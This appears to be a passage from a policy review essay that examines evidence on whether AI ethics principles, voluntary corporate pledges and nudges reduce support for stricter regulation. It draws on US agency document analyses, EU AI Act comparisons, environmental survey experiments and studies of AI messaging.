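But worries about safety can also lead to a restrictive rule. If the complaint is that nobody could control a future system, rather than that it is biased, the obvious remedy is not to build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Prominent AI researchers signed it. The OpenAI employees who later signed the petition on pacing AI development also used their employer's vocabulary to ask for something that could slow its business.

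The shift to safety may therefore have changed which restrictive rules people discuss. The new vocabulary suits limits on developing the most powerful systems much better than limits on everyday uses, such as scoring job applicants. Wilfley and colleagues counted words rather than remedies, so their study can't confirm this.

### What US agencies proposed

Government documents are a better place to look for remedies, because agencies are supposed to recommend something. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, the political scientist Schiff (2023) analyzed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the US government had listed as its key AI strategy documents. Schiff labeled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, remedies and frames they contained.

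Schiff found the ethics frame in 57 of the 63 documents, compared with 59 for innovation and 37 for international rivalry. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, and ethics in only 12. Agencies tended to put ethics in introductions and mission statements and to say less about it when describing specific actions.

Most of the remedies Schiff recorded were ways of getting more AI. Four kinds made up 53% of the total: cooperation, overwhelmingly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; and training for workers. Standards, risk assessments, transparency and technical fixes for ethical problems were less common. None of Schiff's 16 categories is a ban. Schiff revised the categories while reading, so frequent calls for bans would probably have led to a separate category, though the existing ones could include a few. Agencies called constantly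 for retraining workers but almost never for a stronger social safety net or redistributive taxes.

The way agencies wrote about trust helps explain the pattern. The Department of Commerce worried that suspicions of bias or unfairness "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". The Department of Homeland Security wrote that building public trust could protect the department's reputation. In these passages, fairness is valuable because it helps AI spread. A ban can't serve that purpose, so an official who thinks this way has no reason to propose one, however unfair the technology is.

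Schiff's results are among the clearest evidence that a large body of official text combined ethical language with a narrow set of remedies, but they don't show that companies' ethics language caused the narrowness. Schiff suggests that officials may have found sweeping reforms politically unacceptable, or preferred problems that engineers seemed able to fix. Agencies also have limited powers; the highway safety agency can demand safer self-driving cars but can't do much about inequality. All of these factors would have kept bans and redistribution out of the documents even if companies had published no ethics principles.

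Without ethics talk, the documents might have been narrower still. Schiff thinks the attention to ethics may be unprecedented in technology policy, and that risk assessments and standards could lead to more ambitious goals later. One Air Force document includes the warning that AI "is not the solution to every problem". Schiff was the only coder. The documents come almost entirely from the executive branch, so they leave out congressional hearings and bills, where proposals for a ban would be more likely to appear.

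Ordinary people had a small part in these plans. Agencies mentioned the public in 46 documents, recommended engaging with it in only 24, and treated public opinion as a factor of interest in just 13. When agencies wanted to involve experts from industry or government, they often specified roles, institutions and even timelines.

### Did the public lead Congress?

A follow-up study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), examined whether legislators pay attention to what the public says about AI. It used 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" and 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, along with 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Software searched each text for words associated with ethics, economic innovation or international competition. A text could fall into several of these categories or none.

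If interest in AI was growing everywhere, tweets from the public and from Congress would both rise even if legislators never read a public tweet. A time-series model therefore first accounts for the overall trend and for the tendency of one busy week to follow another. It then tests whether weeks that were unusually busy for the public were also unusually busy for Congress. The table shows what Schiff found when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a number normally varies.

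| Subject | Public tweets | Tweets from Congress | Extra tweets from Congress that week | Increase over its average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if no link existed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and the results for AI in general and for innovation meet that standard.

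In the other direction, a similar rise in tweets from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. A second model predicted the activity of the public, Congress and the newspaper from what all three had done in the previous two weeks, and it produced the same pattern. Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic aspects, but not on ethics.

"Led" here means that public tweets helped predict tweets from Congress. Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect, since an outside event could have prompted both. People who tweet with "#AI" are also unlikely to resemble voters in general.

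The result for ethics is unclear. Congress averaged only about two ethics tweets a week, and the estimated increase of 13% isn't far below the 20% for innovation. The public may have had no influence on this subject, or it may have had some that the data were too sparse to detect.

The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, the same years in which companies published most of their principles. If ethics talk was meant to keep legislators from worrying about AI, it did not work very well. It may even have given them things to worry about, though campaigners, researchers and scandals could equally explain the rise. The tweets can't show whether legislators considered fewer remedies, because a tweet demanding a ban on facial recognition and one praising a bias test would both count as ethics.

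### Whose remedies reach the news

Most people learn about AI from the news rather than from company principles, so journalists' choices could matter more than anything in the guidelines. In Schiff's data, 68% of the *New York Times* articles on AI contain at least one ethics word, but 90% contain at least one innovation word. A long article about a company's profits could count toward both figures with a single sentence on privacy.

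Counting the people journalists quote reveals more about whose remedies readers encounter. The best-known count is an old one, from 2018, when J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then at Oxford, studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

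This would help companies keep the discussion on their preferred remedies just by launching products, even without an ethics program. But a journalist may quote an executive in order to criticize the company, and coverage has changed a great deal since chatbots became popular. Even early coverage did more than repeat the companies' preferences. Schiff cites a 2020 study by Leila Ouchchy and colleagues, which found that the most common recommendation in media coverage of AI was to encourage public involvement.

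### European guidelines, law and company replies

In Europe, officials and companies wrote about the same subjects before and after a binding law became a prospect, so their texts can be compared over time. In *Talking Past Each Other?*, Evers (2024) compared documents by the European Commission, Google and Microsoft from 2017 to June 2023, checking separately whether the three used the same words and whether they meant the same things.

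Until the Commission turned to legislation, it and the companies used very similar language. All three named safety, privacy, accountability and fairness among their principles, and treated fairness mainly as the removal of bias by technical means. The ethics guidelines that Evers attributes to the Commission also mentioned, though only in a sentence or so, that unfair competition and opaque markets can cause harm. The companies left this out. They also wrote too vaguely about transparency to show whether they agreed with the Commission.

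The disagreements became public after the Commission announced its plans for a law in 2020 and proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal would have let regulators examine a company's training data and source code. Google and Microsoft objected, citing security, trade secrets and data protection. The proposal also required data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which Google called "a level of perfection that is not technically feasible". The Commission wanted one law for all sectors that specified how companies should meet its requirements, while the companies wanted separate rules for each sector that set targets and let them choose the method.

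Evers interprets this as a shared language that hid conflict until a binding law forced the companies to say what they really wanted. Part of the change has a simpler explanation, since a company's reply to a detailed bill will be more specific than a page of principles. Evers acknowledges that the study can't prove the proposal caused the change, and that two companies are a small sample.

If Evers is right, the companies and officials could still think of other rules during the years of vague agreement but had no reason to argue about them. That supports the claim that fewer options were under discussion and counts against the claim that imagination weakened, at least among professional lobbyists and regulators. Yet most of the renewed argument was about moderate regulation, such as how to check a dataset. Evers examined transparency and fairness in detail, but not the practices the Commission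 proposed to prohibit, so the study could have missed a dispute about bans.

Evers found that the Commission's bill treated fairness more narrowly than the ethics guidelines had, which is awkward for critics who want law in place of ethics. The guidelines had discussed human prejudice and how organizations make decisions, while the bill concentrated on flaws in data.

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) found the same tendency on a larger scale. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, they compared the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines with the 2024 AI Act and the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots. They asked the same questions of each text, including what future it describes as desirable, who it says should be responsible and what risks it identifies.

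The ethics guidelines were the broadest. They gave roles to citizens as well as to developers and regulators, and they included effects on society and the environment. They also contained a warning that no code of ethics can replace ethical reasoning. The 2025 code is mostly about procedures. Developers who sign it promise to write a plan for managing serious risks, keep reports up to date and make particular executives responsible. Under this approach, a system counts as trustworthy if its developer has documented it properly. The code leaves out the environment and the people who label data for AI systems.

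Oleart and Flores Moleón also accuse the AI Act of ignoring AI's material costs, which goes too far because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use. They are open about their politics, describing the EU's talk of "human-centric" AI as "political bullshit", and a more sympathetic reader might have classified some passages differently. The code is also narrow partly because it is meant to help companies comply with specific duties in the Act, so it would not be expected to discuss whether society needs chatbots.

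Even with these reservations, the comparison doesn't fit a simple story in which ethics narrows debate and law reopens it. The ethics guidelines took the broader view of AI's effects, although industry representatives made up half of the group behind them. But the group had also removed the red lines from the guidelines, while the AI Act prohibits some practices outright. A document can raise many concerns and still offer only mild remedies, so which text ranks first depends on whether researchers count topics or restrictive rules.

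Oleart and Flores Moleón see all three texts as stages of one development, since each presents AI as generally beneficial and certain to spread. The theory of sociotechnical imaginaries would predict this. The ethics guidelines can't have introduced the assumption on their own, because the Commission had already launched a strategy to promote AI before it appointed the expert group.

### Omissions and readers

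If guidelines never mention a ban, that is weak evidence that their writers didn't think of one, and even weaker evidence that other people stopped thinking of one. The writers may have removed the option during negotiations, as the European expert group did, or left it out because they were writing for engineers who have no power to ban anything. An agency may leave out a prohibition because only Congress could enact one.

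What a text leaves out is even weaker evidence of what its readers can imagine, because they don't get all their ideas from one text. In 2017, when several of the seven value statements were already public, the technologist and organizer Nabil Hassein asked whose interests facial recognition would serve if it could reliably identify Black people. Someone who read the Partnership's tenets could also have read Hassein. Employees at several companies campaigned under the slogan "Tech Won't Build It" against software for war and immigrant detention. Greene and colleagues mention both Hassein and the campaign.

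Readers can also disagree with a text they know well. When Axon set up its ethics board in 2018, its chief executive, Rick Smith, said it would be "both naive and counterproductive" to say that police shouldn't have the new technologies. The board had no veto, but in June 2019 it advised Axon not to put facial recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed not to for the time being. The members still considered not building the technology, though unlike most readers they were experts with time to think about it.

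Readers may also overlook a remedy that a text includes. The Toronto Declaration mentions not deploying a system, but only in one tentative sentence of a long document, and a reader may remember only the advice on avoiding discrimination. It takes experiments to find out whether readers of such texts think of fewer remedies.

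## Experiments on voluntary company measures

Political scientists and legal scholars have run experiments to test whether voluntary action by companies reduces people's support for a law that would require more, a question close to the critics' complaint. Nearly all of these experiments are about the environment, and the companies in them make pledges about plastic, pesticides or cars rather than publish ethics principles. But the political situation is similar in that an industry facing a strict law takes a milder step of its own, and people then decide whether they still want the law.

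### Why a voluntary step could lower or raise support

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, compare three levels of protection: the level current rules require (q), the level companies reach voluntarily (v), and the level a proposed strict law would require (p). The voluntary level is higher than the current requirement but lower than the proposed one (q < v < p).

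Before the companies act, someone deciding whether to support the law compares it (p) with the status quo (q). Afterwards, she compares it with the companies' voluntary measures (v). The law now adds less because the companies have already made part of the change it would require, which gives her a reason not to support it.

We can work out who changes sides by making the simple assumption that each person has a preferred level and supports whichever option is closer to it. Suppose current rules require cars to get 39 miles per gallon and a proposed law would require 60. The midpoint between them is 49.5, so anyone who prefers more than that supports the law. If carmakers voluntarily promise 50, the midpoint rises to 55, and people who prefer a level between 49.5 and 55 switch to opposing the law. People who want 60 or more still support it.

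The same step could also raise support. Carmakers that have already reached 50 are closer to 60, so the law may look less costly. Their promise shows that cleaner cars are feasible, and may convince people that there was a problem to solve. Support could stay the same if the effects that raise it and lower it cancel out, or if people don't believe the promise.

In this model, support for a law can fall without anyone being fooled. If companies really solve half of a problem, a ban achieves less than before, and a reasonable person may decide that its benefits no longer justify its drawbacks. Ethics washing is a concern when the voluntary step changes very little and support for the law still falls.

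### Six environmental laws

Malhotra and colleagues tested this with steps of two sizes, which they called shallow and deep. They set the sizes by looking up what the law required and what companies were already doing. The wording is in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*

| Proposed law | Shallow voluntary step | Deep voluntary step |
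|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | Stop fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | Stop fishing in 40% |
| Require new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | Reach 40 | Reach 50 |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonics, insecticides that may kill bees | Train farmers to use them safely | Also stop selling them to farmers whose crops attract bees |
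| Ban plastic containers for packaged food and drink | Use 30% recycled material | Use 70% |
| Ban wind turbines where birds may be at risk | Cut bird deaths by 25% | Cut them by 60% |

Five of the six laws are bans, so the study is mostly about restrictive rules. Two of the voluntary steps also look a lot like company ethics programs. Free training for farmers leaves the insecticide on sale, much as ethics training for engineers leaves a product on sale, and labels identify genetically modified food for customers without removing it from sale.

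Respondents read arguments for and against a law and said whether they supported it. They then imagined that companies had taken a voluntary step, either shallow or deep, and answered again. Each person eventually saw two versions, one in which every company in the industry took part and one in which only half did. Malhotra and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support).

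They put these questions to voters, activists and government officials. The 1,708 voters came from a commercial survey panel. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 who had signed a petition on climate change. The officials came from two surveys, one completed by 923 people and the other by 608.

When every company took a shallow step, average support for the law fell by 14 points among the Audubon affiliates, from 69 to 55. It fell from 50 by about 10 points among the public, and from 39 by 9 points among officials. Support barely changed when only half of the companies took part.

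Wind turbines did not fit the general pattern. They are an unusual case because a ban would protect birds but restrict a clean source of energy, so someone who cares about the environment could reasonably support or oppose it.

The size of the step mattered less than the midpoint calculation would suggest. Among the Audubon affiliates, a deep step by the whole industry lowered support by 20 or 21 points, depending on which of three questions they answered, and a shallow one lowered it by 13 to 16, well over half as much. In the car example, a shallow promise of 40 miles per gallon raises the midpoint only from 49.5 to 50, which should change very few minds. Respondents may not have known the current rules, so they may have overestimated how much the companies were offering. They may also have responded more to a whole industry agreeing to act than to what it had agreed to do.

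This is the strongest experimental support for the critics, because it suggests that an industry can ease much of the political pressure on it with modest voluntary measures. The result for officials also bears on Wagner's argument that policymakers choose ethics as an easier option than law. But only about 9% of the invited officials completed the first survey, and 6% completed the second. Most held local office, so few could have voted on a national ban.

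The design may have exaggerated the effect. People who give an opinion on a ban, then hear about a voluntary step and are asked again, may guess that the researchers expect a different answer. The weak response to half-industry schemes counts against this explanation, since those questions gave respondents the same hint. However, some of that weakness came from the order of the questions. Audubon affiliates who considered the half-industry scheme first lowered their support for a ban by 3 to 6 points, while those who had already considered the whole industry acting hardly changed theirs, probably because half an industry seemed less impressive by comparison.

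Each question also offered only one law. A respondent who stopped supporting a ban on neonics might have wanted strict licensing instead, or no new law at all, and the results don't show which. The study therefore can't test the critics' claim about demand for regulation separately from their claim about the range of options.

### Studies that found the opposite, or nothing

The effect doesn't always appear. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied politically contested practices such as keeping hens out of cages and managing forests sustainably. They asked whether people become less interested in requiring such a practice once companies announce they are adopting it, or whether the announcement alerts them to a problem that needs a law. In two studies, an announcement could increase support for legislation, though this depended on people's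 political views.

In a larger project, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two experiments with a total of more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies and real pledges. ESG, the usual name for this kind of company program, stands for environmental, social and governance. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

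In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste, and all were asked about laws that give customers a deposit back when they return a bottle. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for these laws. The pledges made Coca-Cola seem more moral and more credible, but didn't make people more likely to agree with the company when it took a position for or against a deposit law. These results fit poorly with the theory that firms build a good reputation to head off regulation.

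The other experiment gave the pledges a better chance of reducing support for regulation. Kim and colleagues chose neonics because few people have firm opinions about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. They described Walmart's efforts to protect bees, added an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among those who had not.

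Two opposing reactions may explain why the change was so small. Participants who read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to fight the law, which was associated with more support.

Walmart is one company, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that a whole industry acting together lowers support. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry test and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points. The original drop was largest on this issue, so the fact that it nearly disappeared here is a serious problem for the original result, at least for the general public. The experiment included no officials and did not examine activists separately,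 so it doesn't test the earlier findings about those groups.

### Swiss voters and accusations of greenwashing

Switzerland's Responsible Business Initiative, a proposal that went to a national vote, would have made Swiss companies responsible for certain human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. During the campaign, in November 2018, the political scientist Thomas Bernauer and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 Swiss citizens, partly to learn whether voluntary measures "could mitigate political demands for more state regulation", according to *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019).

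*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,564 participants. About 60% supported state intervention to begin with. Self-regulation by companies reduced this support, but the reduction was substantial only when the voluntary measures were credible.

On this evidence, a vague statement of values should do little to protect a company from regulation, and a pledge that people have reason to trust should do more. But the effect depends on whether the pledge looks credible, and most people can't check what happens inside a company. A respected university or non-profit may make a pledge look credible by putting its name on a company's program, which fits Phan and colleagues' argument about why companies pay for ethics research.

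The initiative narrowly won the popular vote in November 2020 but failed because most cantons rejected it. Milder reporting and checking duties took effect instead. The outcome can't show what voluntary measures contributed, because business groups and the government also campaigned openly against the initiative.

*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022), another Swiss experiment, studied the effect of accusing companies of insincerity. The 2,112 participants considered either plastic packaging in shops or climate-friendly cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as a promise by retailers to cut Swiss households' plastic waste by almost 5%. A third read about the same efforts, followed by a magazine-style article that accused the companies of exaggerating and said that claims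 like theirs were often "a bold lie".

The accusation made readers less convinced that the voluntary measures substantially helped the environment. Their agreement was 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of people who had read the neutral text. But the two groups hardly differed in their support for a law that would make companies report on their progress, or for one that would drastically cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars.

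An accusation of ethics washing may fail in the same way, persuading people that a company's principles are hollow but not that the state should step in. Many participants already favored regulating plastic, so there was little room for the article to raise support. Kolcava also notes that some seemed to draw a different lesson, since people who read the accusation in the packaging version put more responsibility on consumers.

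Political views mattered here too. People on the left and people with strong environmental attitudes tended to support laws less after reading about voluntary efforts. Support on the right tended to rise, but that increase could be due to chance. If this pattern is real, voluntary measures mainly weaken support among people who would otherwise campaign for a law, which would also fit the large drop among Audubon affiliates. An average for the whole public could then hide a politically important change, because a law needs committed supporters as well as a majority.

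Companies' actions and their ethical language may even have opposite effects on public demand for state action. In *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*, the same Swiss group found that telling people about international norms on business and human rights can strengthen that demand. Such norms set out what companies owe to others, whereas a pledge is an assurance that companies are already dealing with it. An AI principle such as "our systems should be fair" does some of both.

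The Swiss researchers also found that citizens would accept a less stringent government mandate if more groups helped design it, according to NRP 73 (2021), the research program behind the project. Expert panels and public consultations on AI could therefore soften demands for strict rules even if no company made a promise. That would be a loss only if the participants had no real influence.

### Nudges and a carbon tax

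A mild remedy can compete with a strict one even when it doesn't come from companies. Governments often use nudges, which change how choices are presented without forbidding or taxing anything. For example, a government can require electricity suppliers to sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opt out.

Some economists suspected that nudges reduced support for stronger policies, but for years they had little evidence. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recounts how Richard Thaler, who helped invent the idea of nudging, objected in a 2017 blog post that the only source cited for one such claim was a newspaper opinion piece co-written by the economist George Loewenstein. Puzzled that the opinion piece offered no evidence, David Hagmann and Emily Ho designed a test with Loewenstein.

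Their six experiments appeared in 2019. In most of them, online participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. Some were offered only the tax, while others were also offered the renewable energy nudge and could choose both. Later experiments varied which policy people decided on first.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support with a nudge available, or after deciding on one |
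|---|---|---|
| Online participants, first test | 70% | 55% |
| Costs of the tax emphasized, energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costs of the tax emphasized, retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Larger online sample | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final test, no further information | 70% | 60% |
| Final test, participants told how little the nudge achieves | 70% | 72% |

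If people simply disliked adopting two policies at once, the retirement nudge would also have reduced support for the tax, but only the nudge that addressed the same problem as the tax did. Asking about the tax first didn't reduce support for that milder policy. Two of the comparisons not in the table showed gaps of about 8 points, too small to rule out chance.

Over half of the public policy graduates had held jobs that influenced policy, so professional knowledge did not protect people from the effect. In the final test, however, a short correction returned support for the tax to its original level. It told some participants that the nudge would have a small effect on total emissions and that most emissions came from other sources. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling people that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well.

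The correction suggests a practical answer to the critics' worry. If the supermarket chain announces it has closed the accent gap in its interview software, a journalist could add that the chain still chooses the criteria and applicants still can't appeal. People might then welcome the repair without treating it as a substitute for other rules. The experiments suggest that this could work for remedies that differ in how much they achieve, but they don't show whether it works when people disagree about what the problem is.

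### Individual remedies and system-wide ones

Loewenstein later developed the idea into a broader criticism of his own field. In a 2022 article with the psychologist Nick Chater, he distinguished between looking for solutions in individual behavior (the "i-frame") and looking for them in the system of rules and incentives people live under (the "s-frame"). Teaching people to read food labels would be an i-frame response to obesity, while taxing sugar and restricting advertising would be s-frame responses.

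Chater and Loewenstein argue that behavioral scientists, themselves included, spent too long on the i-frame, which treats social problems as problems of individual behavior. Its remedies usually have small effects, and they can draw attention away from laws that would do more. Companies that oppose such laws have an interest in promoting the i-frame. The oil company BP, for example, helped popularize the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and makers of drinks and packaging funded campaigns that blamed litter on the people who dropped it.

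Powles and Nissenbaum make a similar argument, that repairing bias diverts people from asking whether a system should exist. A bias test isn't an individual remedy in Chater and Loewenstein's sense, though, because it changes a product rather than a customer. In both arguments, an interested party supports a real but limited remedy, and other people then neglect a larger one.

Critics replied that individual and system-wide remedies often help each other. People who change their own habits may become more willing to support a law, and a law works better if officials understand how people will respond to it. Behavioral scientists also advise on taxes and regulation, so the division between the two is less clear in practice. Evidence that companies promoted a remedy also doesn't show that a stricter law would have passed without it.

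The experimental evidence on this wider argument is mixed. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that focusing people on their own environmentally friendly behavior rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. An MIT working paper found that giving people the chance to invest in climate-oriented funds did not reduce their support for climate regulation, according to Changemakr's *Sustainable investors more likely to engage on climate policy*. A mild remedy seems to displace support for stronger rules only under particular conditions, such as when people believe it will largely solve the problem.

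### How far the results apply to AI ethics

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading an AI company's principles or safety pledges changes people's support for AI laws. The closest result is from the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was to allow them under set standards. Those standards would be mandatory, so the poll compared two kinds of law rather than a law and a voluntary measure.

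The environmental studies mostly told respondents about specific actions companies would take, such as fishing in fewer places, recycling more plastic or no longer selling an insecticide to certain farmers. A typical ethics principle doesn't commit a company to anything that specific. If only credible measures substantially reduce support for laws, as in the Swiss study, principles alone should have less effect than those pledges did. A bias test that outsiders could repeat would be more like the actions in these studies.

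For AI, whether a pledge comes from one company or a whole industry may matter more than its wording. Google's 2018 principles, like Walmart's efforts to protect bees, come from a single company, whereas the Partnership on AI is closer to an industry-wide scheme. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, joint statements are more likely than separate ones to weaken support for a strict law. But many companies that use AI, such as Walmart, have never joined the Partnership, so people may not see it as representing the whole industry.

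Opinions about AI could also be easier to change than opinions about plastic, because the technology and the proposed laws are less familiar. But Kim and colleagues chose neonics for a similar reason and still found little displacement. People who distrust technology companies may ignore their pledges.

None of these experiments tested which rules people think of on their own. Every respondent who was asked about banning neonics had just read that a ban was possible, with arguments for and against it, so even someone who would never have thought of a ban was recorded as supporting or opposing one. The studies can show that people like a stricter option less after hearing about a milder one, but not that they would have failed to think of the stricter option.

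To test which rules people can imagine, researchers would have to ask an open question before showing any list of laws. They could tell everyone about the accent gap in the interview software, and tell one of two groups that the company had announced a fairness program. They would then ask what should be done and count how many people in each group mentioned a ban, a worker veto or human interviewers. A third group could read the company's principles without hearing about a program, which would separate the effect of ethical language from the effect of company action.

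## Experiments and polls on AI

Nobody seems to have tested AI companies' own principles on voters. But researchers have run experiments with other messages about AI, and pollsters have asked people to choose between rules written by companies and rules written by governments.

### Messages about bias and power

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports the most extensive set of tests. The institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to describe social problems, was looking for language that would build support for regulating AI.

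FrameWorks began by interviewing people to learn what they take for granted. One common assumption, which it calls "bad actors, not rigged systems", is that AI is an objective tool. People who think this way blame AI's harms on whoever misused it and pay little attention to the company or market behind it. FrameWorks says they therefore tend to underestimate the need for government regulation.

This resembles the weakened imagination that critics describe, but company ethics programs are an unlikely cause. IBM released its fairness toolkit because AI can be biased, which people with this mindset doubt. Someone who had absorbed the companies' ethics language would probably be less inclined to see AI as objective. Advertising that presents technology as a convenience is a more plausible source.

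FrameWorks then tested ways of changing such assumptions. Of the 8,255 people who took part, 7,867 were in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with several statements.

One message FrameWorks tested said that AI results often echo society's biases. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher among its readers than in the control group. A second message used the same metaphor but added that the powerful have a lot of control and everyone else has very little, and agreement was 6.5% higher. But FrameWorks tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, and with that many comparisons a few differences will appear by chance.

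Participants also rated policies, from yearly bias checks to more money for enforcing bans on racially biased AI products. The graphs in the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement show changes in beliefs but not in support for these policies, so readers can't tell from them whether any message made people want a stricter law.

FrameWorks advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no awareness, partly because this pushes people's fears of an AI takeover into the background. It also recommends saying that developers and users should make AI serve justice and the public good, which assumes that people will use it. FrameWorks wants to expose corporate power, but its recommended language makes some dangers less prominent and treats the technology's arrival as settled, much as the early company principles did.

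### Good news, bad news and legislators

Company ethics language usually reassures people, so experiments with good news about AI are a closer match for it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested both good and bad news on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy and speeds the move away from fossil fuels. Others read that AI consumes as much energy as whole countries. The researchers attributed each text either to a scientist or to a news outlet, and a control group read neither text. Participants answered on scales from -100 to 100.

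| What participants rated | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | -29.4 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | -4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | -6.3 |

The paper's abstract states that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 4-point drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Only the version attributed to a news outlet produced a significant drop, of 6 points (p = 0.034). These tests counted only changes in the direction the researchers had predicted. Testing for changes in either direction would roughly double the p-values, so the 6-point drop would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold either.

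Reading a short text about AI's effects on the environment changed people's beliefs about AI much more than what they wanted the government to do to AI companies. The positive text clearly increased support for one policy, a subsidy related to energy-efficient buildings, which the text also discussed. Framing theory predicts this kind of match between message and policy. But the texts described environmental effects rather than how companies behave, so they resemble advertising more than ethics principles.

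In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed a US survey experiment that varied the source and content of messages about racial bias in automated decisions, job losses and the social effects of large language models, and measured support for policies regulating AI. It made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. But neither had a product to defend, and readers might treat a company executive differently. A test of ethics talk could use the same design with a company among the sources.

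Legislators matter more than most readers because they decide which bills get a hearing. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others contained expert information, and some only introduced the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked the links or signed up for a webinar.

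Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than those who received only the introduction, and expert information increased engagement by about as much. Legislators in both parties were as interested in stories about ethical and social harm as in stories about the economy or competition with China. Those from states that had not yet passed a law on AI were especially likely to respond.

This counts against the idea that ethical language makes lawmakers lose interest in AI, at least when the language describes a harm. A company's assurance that it takes fairness seriously might have a different effect. We also can't tell from clicks which law a legislator has in mind, since someone moved by Williams's arrest could propose an accuracy standard or a ban.

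### Does one worry push out another?

Some critics say that technology companies benefit from talk of human extinction because it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Researchers ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. A control group read nothing, while the other participants each read five headlines with opening sentences. One group read warnings about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in a single style so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

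The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If this worry had displaced concern about present harms, the same people should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table compares the two groups. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
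|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Second | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

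Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The one decrease, in how serious people thought present harms would be, came very close to significance in the second experiment. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably chance.

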